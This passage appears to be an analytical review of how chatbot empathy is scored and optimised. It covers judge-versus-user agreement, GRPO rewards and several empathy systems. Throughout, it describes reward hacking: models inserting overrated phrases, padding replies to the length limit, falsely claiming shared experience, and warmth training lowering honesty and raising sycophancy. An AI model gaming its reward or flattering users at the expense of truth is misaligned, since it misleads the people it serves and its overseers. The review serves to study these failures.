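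The model's agreement with the crowdworkers was only between 0.06 and 0.13 on the items about feeling understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. On six items that recipients also rated, the crowdworkers had agreed with the recipients more than the experts had, so the model may have been closer to the experts' view of a good reply than to the recipients'. Kumar and colleagues warn that recipients and crowdworkers may agree partly because both give inflated ratings, perhaps out of politeness. That would weaken the case for crowdworkers, but it wouldn't show that the experts knew how the recipients felt.

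### Users who rate their own conversations

*SENSE-7* compares a judge's scores with ratings from the people in the conversation. Over about four weeks, 109 employees of a large technology company used an AI assistant for their own purposes, from writing emails to personal troubles, and rated every reply afterwards. The researchers assigned each person one of four assistants without saying which. The 695 conversations averaged ten turns each, and participants marked empathy as relevant in only 46 per cent of the turns. A judge that scores every turn will therefore score many replies for which the user wouldn't have given a score.

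Conversations with at least one turn that the user rated "poor" or "very poor" received overall ratings 0.66 points lower on a five-point scale, after the researchers adjusted for the assistant, the topic and the user's characteristics. In a ten-turn conversation, lowering one turn's rating from 4 to 2 reduces the average by only 0.2. An average over turns therefore probably understates how much one bad reply matters to the user, although conversations with a poor turn may also have been worse in other ways.

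GPT-4o then judged 672 conversations, using their full text and definitions of the seven dimensions. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the users' averaged ratings. On a five-level scale, it matched the users' rating in 48.7 per cent of conversations, while a program that always answered "very good" would have matched it in 47 per cent. GPT-4o came within one level in 96 per cent of conversations, but a program that always answered "good" would have done so in 97 per cent, because users' ratings averaged out to "neutral", "good" or "very good" in 652 of the 672.

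The judge's ratings did reflect something in the text, since both of those programs would have a rank correlation of zero. The task was also hard because nearly all the ratings were high, which left few bad conversations to distinguish from good ones. GPT-4o is well behind current models, and a newer judge would probably do better on cases where the trouble is visible. In one such case, a user told the assistant that its seven suggestions were "kind of overwhelming", and the assistant apologized and then made three more. The user found the empathy superficial, and a careful outside reader might well have agreed.

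In other cases the text contains no sign that the user is dissatisfied. One user rated replies low on empathy because they included no videos, but had never asked for any. The user mentioned wanting videos only in comments written while rating the replies, so nobody could have learned this from the conversation alone.

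## What happens when a model is trained to raise an empathy score?

A judge that scores an occasional reply wrongly can still show which of two chatbots is more empathic on average. Training a chatbot on that judge's scores is riskier, because if some kind of reply scores higher than it deserves, the chatbot learns to write more replies of that kind. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score used in training rises but what it was meant to measure doesn't improve.

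### From score to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own replies, a scorer rates them, and training makes the higher-rated replies more likely. Several recent empathy systems use a version called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of replies to the same message and each reply gets an "advantage" based on how its score compares with the group's average.

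*A* = (*r* − *μ*) / *σ*

where *r* is its reward, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four replies to the message about the care home earn 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation 0.29. The last reply gets an advantage of 1.7, and the others get −0.7, −0.7 and −0.3. Training then makes the last reply more likely, whether it was really the best or just contained a phrase that the scorer overrates.

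Researchers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the penalty has strength *β*, the best trade-off between reward and penalty gives each reply a probability proportional to

original probability × *e*^(reward / *β*)

Suppose that 2 per cent of a model's replies contain an overrated phrase and get a reward of 1, while equally good replies without it get 0. In a study that only measures these replies, the mistake raises the average score by 0.02. With *β* = 0.2, training to the ideal solution would multiply the odds of an overrated reply by *e*⁵ ≈ 148, raising the share of such replies from 2 to about 75 per cent. Real training moves towards this solution but doesn't reach it exactly.

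EPITOME's classifier has a weakness of this kind. Adding "I feel the same way" to almost any reply made it detect understanding. This hardly affects a survey of technical-support chats, because technicians rarely write that phrase, but a model trained to raise the score can learn to use it in every reply.

### Rewriting supporters' replies

In *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2021) used EPITOME scores as a reward to train PARTNER, a system that edits replies people have written. PARTNER reads a seeker's post and a supporter's reply, chooses where to insert or replace a sentence, and writes the new sentence. It is based on GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

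The researchers foresaw that a system rewarded only for empathy could turn every reply into "That must have been really hard for you", so they also rewarded fluent text, sentences that fit together, content specific to the seeker's post, and variety across replies.

Even with these extra terms, the reward does not measure whether the new sentences are true. In the researchers' example of a good rewrite, a seeker writes, "I can't deal with this part of my bipolar. I need help." The supporter's "Don't worry!" becomes "Being Manic is no fun. It's scary!", followed by an expression of sympathy. The new reply is warmer and more specific, but the seeker hasn't mentioned mania, and bipolar disorder also involves depression. EPITOME gives more points for naming a feeling explicitly, so it favours a confident guess over a careful question about which part is hard.

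The EPITOME score was also the automatic measure of success. By that measure, PARTNER improved empathy over 35 per cent more than rival methods, which isn't surprising for a system trained on the score. Experts in clinical psychology also preferred PARTNER's rewrites, and this is better evidence because they didn't use the classifier. But they were judging expressed empathy, and no seeker said whether the rewrites helped.

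### A trial with 300 peer supporters

HAILEY, PARTNER's successor, offers supporters suggestions as they write. Sharma, Lin and colleagues tested it in 2021 with 300 TalkLife users and reported the results in *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*. Each user received a short lesson on empathy and then answered ten old posts outside the platform. The researchers randomly assigned 139 users to write with HAILEY and 161 to write without it.

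Replies written with HAILEY averaged 1.77 out of 6 on EPITOME, against 1.48 without it, a rise of about 20 per cent, or 0.24 standard deviations. The researchers treated the 3,000 replies as independent in their test, although each person wrote ten. If two replies by the same person correlate at 0.2, the *t* statistic falls from 5.46 to about 3.3, which is still significant. The larger problem is that PARTNER, which writes HAILEY's suggestions, was trained to raise this same score, so part of the rise shows only that supporters accepted those suggestions.

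Other TalkLife users also compared the replies without using the score. They found the reply written with HAILEY more empathic 46.8 per cent of the time and the other reply more empathic 37.4 per cent, with ties in the rest. So the gain isn't just an artefact of the classifier, but it is modest. The people who had written the original posts never saw the replies, and the researchers leave perceived empathy for future work.

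Supporters who said afterwards that they had found writing difficult seemed to benefit most, averaging a score of 1.74 with HAILEY and 1.25 without it. But HAILEY may have influenced who reported difficulty, so those who reported it with HAILEY may not have been comparable to those who reported it without. Supporters who used more suggestions also wrote more empathic replies, and this pattern was stronger in EPITOME scores than in people's ratings. We would expect this if some suggestions suited the classifier better than they suited readers.

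One participant complained that the feedback "would consistently assume I've been through the same thing." The reward may explain this, since EPITOME gives higher scores to replies that describe a similar experience. A supporter who accepted such a suggestion without having had the experience would score higher by saying something false.

The researchers also showed 30 participants the EPITOME scores of their own replies instead of suggested sentences. The classifier's scores and the human ratings led to different conclusions about whether this helped.

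### A simulated user's mood

Newer systems write whole replies, and many take their reward from a large language model instead of EPITOME's classifier. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses DeepSeek-V3 to play a person with a life story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply, DeepSeek-V3 reasons about how the person would feel, updates a mood score from 0 to 100 and writes the person's next message. The conversation lasts up to ten turns, and the reward is the final score divided by 100.

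This has an advantage over scoring single replies, because a chatbot that misses the person's main concern should end with a low score even if each reply sounds kind. Wang and colleagues call the reward "verifiable" because the simulator works out every change in mood in recorded reasoning steps. Those steps show how the simulator reached its score, but not whether a real person would have felt the same.

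Training raised the score of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 13.3 to 79.2, but the test used the same simulator as the reward, so it was not an independent evaluation. The best version had to plan before each reply. Without the planning step, models tended to settle on safe lines such as "You're not alone", yet one still scored 68.3, so the simulated user was apparently fairly easy to comfort with generic reassurance.

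### Closeness to the question

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Empathy-R1*, based their reward on answers that counsellors had written to long Chinese posts about mental health. They trained a reward model (a model whose score serves as the training signal for another model) to turn questions and answers into vectors. For a question *q*, a counsellor's answer *a*⁺ and an unsuitable answer *a*⁻, the training penalty was

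max(0, sim(*q*, *a*⁻) − sim(*q*, *a*⁺) + *m*)

If the counsellor's answer has a similarity of 0.7 to the question and the unsuitable one has 0.6, a margin *m* of 0.2 gives a penalty of 0.1. The penalty is zero if the counsellor's answer scores at least 0.2 higher. Unsuitable answers included replies with the wrong emotion, generic sentences and answers to other people's questions.

The chatbot then earned 1 point if its answer was close enough to the question, in a space where good answers should lie near their questions, and 0 otherwise. It earned another point for working through the seeker's emotions, beliefs and intentions in a fixed format before answering. Neither point depended on matching a particular counsellor's answer. Using generic sentences as bad examples should make stock phrases less likely to earn the first point, but a reply could still earn it by staying on the seeker's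 topic without helping.

The human evaluation was independent of this reward. Twenty members of the public ranked replies from six models to a sample of posts, and put Empathy-R1's reply first 44.3 per cent of the time. The next best model came first 16.3 per cent of the time. Empathy-R1 therefore came first 2.7 times as often, although Yao and colleagues describe its lead as nearly fourfold. On an older set of questions, the lead was smaller, at 37.5 per cent to 28.0 per cent. The instructions also told raters to consider fluency and practical suggestions, so the reply they ranked first wasn't necessarily the most empathic.

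### Replies that grew to the maximum length

*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of reward hacking in this group. The researchers trained a companion chatbot with two rewards, one for empathy and one for sounding human. For the empathy reward, a judge model compared each reply with a reference answer written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The chatbot earned 1 if the judge rated its reply higher and 0 if not.

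They compared this judge with WorldPM, a reward model that scores each reply on a continuous scale. They also tried two judges of human-sounding language, one of which saw only the reply. The second test in the table used unfamiliar data for the empathy models and deliberately hard examples for the other two.

| Reward model | Accuracy, first test (%) | Accuracy, second test (%) | Effect in training |
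|---|---|---|---|
| WorldPM (empathy) | 98.0 | 78.3 | Replies grew to the length limit |
| Empathy judge | 93.3 | 69.0 | Reward rose steadily |
| Human-sounding, reply only | 90.8 | 90.6 | Natural but illogical replies |
| Human-sounding, with context | 89.5 | 31.3 | Usable |

In both pairs, the reward model with the better test results did worse in training. The comparison of the empathy models is slightly unfair, because the judge had to choose correctly whichever reply came first, but this doesn't change the main point. A test set contains replies that people or other models have already written, whereas during training the chatbot keeps producing new replies and finds the ones that the reward model gets wrong.

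Zhang and colleagues had trained WorldPM on pairs of good and bad answers, and the good answers tended to be longer. Length therefore helped WorldPM identify good answers in the test, but it also let a model trained to raise WorldPM's score do so by writing longer answers that were no better. The judge that saw only the reply had a similar flaw, since it couldn't detect when a natural-sounding sentence made no sense as an answer.

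Several changes reduced reward hacking. When WorldPM compared each reply with a reference answer instead of scoring it alone, hacking began after about 4,000 training samples instead of 3,000. Replacing its continuous scores with a plain yes or no delayed the problem further. Padding that raises the estimated chance of beating the reference from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 0.3 to a continuous reward but nothing to a yes-or-no reward. Both changes only slowed the hacking, because WorldPM still preferred longer replies. The judge that reasoned before deciding avoided the sudden jumps. When training that judge, the researchers multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for its reasoning. Without this factor, the judge's accuracy on new examples soon declined.

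The evaluation was not very independent, because Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the example replies used to build the empathy judge, wrote the reference answers and scored the main empathy tests. In one of these tests, Echo-N1 succeeded in 14 of 30 simulated conversations, while the original model failed in all 30. The improvement is large, but with only 30 conversations, Echo-N1's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 64 per cent. Part of the gain may also come from producing the kind of reply Gemini tends to score highly.

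### Making one weak score count

Adding up separate scores allows a chatbot to compensate for poor understanding with extra warmth. *PERM* (2026) takes a different approach, inspired by Barrett-Lennard's empathy cycle. As Shi and colleagues describe the method, the chatbot first writes a short analysis of the user's situation and then a reply. A judge model rates whether the analysis captures the user's point of view, how well the reply expresses empathy, and whether it meets the user's unspoken need. The empathy reward is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

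*H* = 3 / (1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c*)

For ratings of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the harmonic mean is 3 / (1.11 + 1.11 + 5) = 0.42, while the plain average is 0.67. The incentives differ even more. Raising the weakest rating from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.125 to the harmonic mean, about nineteen times as much as raising one of the 0.9s to 1. Either change would add 0.033 to the plain average.

The reward also includes a "bystander" rating for qualities such as clarity and accuracy. In the version Shi and colleagues ran, the reward fell by 0.001 for each token beyond 768, so a 1,000-token reply lost about 0.23.

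The harmonic mean is a sensible protection against replies that score well on some ratings and badly on others, but it can't correct a mistake that affects all three. One judge supplies all three ratings, including the one for the user's side of Barrett-Lennard's cycle, which only a real recipient could give.

*PERM* reports gains of more than 10 per cent on tests of emotional intelligence and everyday conversation. In a user study, over 70 per cent of participants preferred the trained model's replies. Of these results, the user study depends least on the reward used in training.

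### Criteria that change with each turn

The rewards described so far apply the same standard throughout a conversation. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is a mistake, because someone may want comfort at first and practical help later. Before each reply, their method, CARE, generates new criteria and sets weights for three kinds of empathy: cognitive, affective (emotional) and proactive, which means helping the person to move forward. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores the reply on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted average of these scores.

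Suppose a reply scores 0.6 for cognitive empathy, 0.9 for affective and 0.2 for proactive. Early in the conversation, when the weights are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, its reward is 0.18 + 0.45 + 0.04 = 0.67. If the seeker then asks what to do next and the weights change to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the same reply's reward is 0.46. A reward with changing weights could also stop encouraging questions once the seeker has been asked enough. EPITOME's total can't adjust in this way, although seekers in the Cheeseburger Therapy sessions tended to feel less heard when supporters asked more questions.

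Huang and colleagues trained the model that writes the reward's criteria to match annotators' choices of the better reply in 2,800 pairs. On 166 new pairs, scoring by these criteria favoured the annotators' choice in 59.4 per cent of cases, up from 49.3 per cent before training. It favoured the other reply in 29.1 per cent and tied in the rest. The reward therefore still favours the reply annotators rejected often enough to leave a good deal of room for reward hacking.

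Huang and colleagues evaluated CARE with three judges, one of which, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, belongs to the same family as the model that supplied the reward. They also tested PERM and RLVER, and all three systems started from the same small model. The table gives scores from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5, in that order.

| System | SentientBench | EQBench3 | EMPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9 / 8 / 32 | 43 / 43 / 32 | 15 / 16 / 23 |
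| PERM | 10 / 9 / 27 | 49 / 47 / 35 | 17 / 15 / 17 |
| RLVER | 47 / 53 / 65 | 44 / 44 / 32 | 26 / 15 / 19 |
| CARE | 91 / 99 / 97 | 56 / 60 / 38 | 96 / 84 / 38 |

RLVER still showed a large gain when new judges scored it, but only on SentientBench, which uses the kind of simulated user it was trained with. It scored about the same as the starting model on EQBench3, and two of the three judges scored it lower on EMPA. Changing the judge therefore does not make an evaluation independent if the test still resembles the training.

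CARE did best in every comparison, but it had some of the same advantages. This version of CARE was trained with RLVER's simulated users, and its three kinds of empathy come from the research behind EMPA. Its gain on EMPA was 80 points when scored by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 68 when scored by Gemini and only 15 when scored by GPT-5.5. Its gains on EQBench3 were between 6 and 16 points, and these are probably a better guide to how much CARE improved because EQBench3 is less closely related to the training.

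Fifteen people with backgrounds related to psychology also compared replies without knowing which system had written them. They chose CARE's 51.5 per cent of the time, RLVER's 24.6 per cent and a third system's 23.9 per cent. This is good evidence that CARE's advantage isn't confined to language-model judges, although these raters, like those judges, were outside readers.

### Does warmth make a model less reliable?

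A model can also get worse at things that the reward doesn't measure. In 2025, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues argued that training for warmth and empathy makes models less accurate and more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. According to Shi and colleagues, Ibrahim's team fine-tuned models on 1,617 ChatGPT conversations after rewriting the replies in a warmer tone. The team tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and honesty under pressure. RLVER and CARE did well on maths and coding tests after training, but such tests wouldn't reveal these problems.

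In their reply of October 2026, Shi and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on casual conversations can make a model worse at factual questions whatever the tone of the replies, so warmth is not to blame. To separate the two effects, they trained each of three models of about 8 billion parameters twice on 15,870 conversations, once with the original replies and once with warm ones. The table gives averages over the three models. The first five rows are percentages, and the last is on a scale from 1 to 5.

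| Test | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 56 | 49 | 50 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 76 | 69 | 71 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 64 | 59 | 59 |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | 50 | 46 | 55 |
| Disagreeing with the user's opinion | 4.8 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Empathy (CounselBench) | 3.66 | 3.16 | 4.26 |

Training on the original replies reduced accuracy as much as training on the warm ones. This is strong evidence that, in these models, the choice of conversations caused most of the losses. Echo-N1 offers some support, as its score on a private test of memory and common sense fell from 45 to 29 after fine-tuning on a mixture of mostly role-play, then rose to 35 during training on the two rewards.

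But other experiments by Shi and colleagues show that warmth can be harmful. They built a smaller training set from questions closer to the tests, which should have reduced the mismatch. Most scores changed little, but training on uniformly warm replies lowered the MASK honesty score in all three models, by an average of 15 points. When the tone of the replies varied with the task, the average MASK score rose by 2 points. Since this experiment had no version with a neutral tone throughout, it can't show how much of the difference came from warmth.

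They also tried the warm style as an instruction, without any training. With the instruction from Ibrahim and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's score on TriviaQA fell from 73 to 62 per cent. Llama 3.1's score on TruthfulQA fell from 74 to 58 per cent, although its maths score rose from 39 to 65. Training data can't explain these losses, because the models hadn't changed. But the ordinary instruction told the model to focus on accuracy and the warm one didn't, so warmth may not be the only cause. An instruction to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts kept GPT-4o-mini's TriviaQA score at 75 per cent. Together, the results suggest that warmth does the most damage when a model applies it to everything.

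### Measuring the gain in empathy

Resolving a dispute about trade-offs also requires a reliable measure of empathy. Shi and colleagues criticise older automatic evaluators for narrow score ranges and for length bias, the tendency to rate longer replies higher regardless of content. One older warmth score was higher for the reply that people found more empathic in only 31 per cent of pairs, which is worse than guessing. The team's own evaluators rated that reply higher in at least 70 per cent of pairs. The models trained on warm replies from the smaller dataset scored highest in 17 of 18 comparisons across these evaluators and two language-model judges.

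But the test of these evaluators doesn't rule out length bias. Each question had two pairs of replies. One pair contained an empathic and an unempathic reply of similar length, and the other contained the empathic reply and a short neutral one. A rule that always chose the longer reply would get about half of the similar-length pairs right. It would also get nearly all of the other pairs right if people nearly always found the empathic reply more empathic than the short one, for a total of about 75 per cent. Results for the similar-length pairs alone would be more informative.

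### Empathy training and sycophancy

Shi and colleagues also trained a model with PERM's reward, which tests the effect of an empathy score more directly than rewriting replies does. A small judge model, GLM-4-9B, supplied the reward, and a different model, GPT-4o, scored empathy after training. The empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, while the model's score fell from 35 to 29 per cent on TriviaQA and from 26 to 20 per cent on MASK. The drop on MASK was about seven of 125 questions, so it could easily be due to chance. The researchers call the experiment preliminary because it had one training run on one model and no control with a different reward.

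Empathy training hardly changed the model's sycophancy. The model disagreed with the user's stated opinion on 3.6 per cent of 900 questions before training and 3.1 per cent afterwards, a difference of four or five answers. The training therefore didn't reduce sycophancy, but this test could barely have detected an increase, because the model already agreed with users more than 96 per cent of the time.

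The questions also concern matters of opinion in politics, philosophy and language research, so agreement doesn't necessarily mean giving up a correct answer. A better test for an empathetic chatbot would have an upset user state something false and measure whether the reply corrects it kindly. Shi and colleagues suggest rewarding empathy and correctness together, and explicitly penalising false agreement. A kind tone then couldn't make up for a false answer, provided the correctness check was hard to fool.
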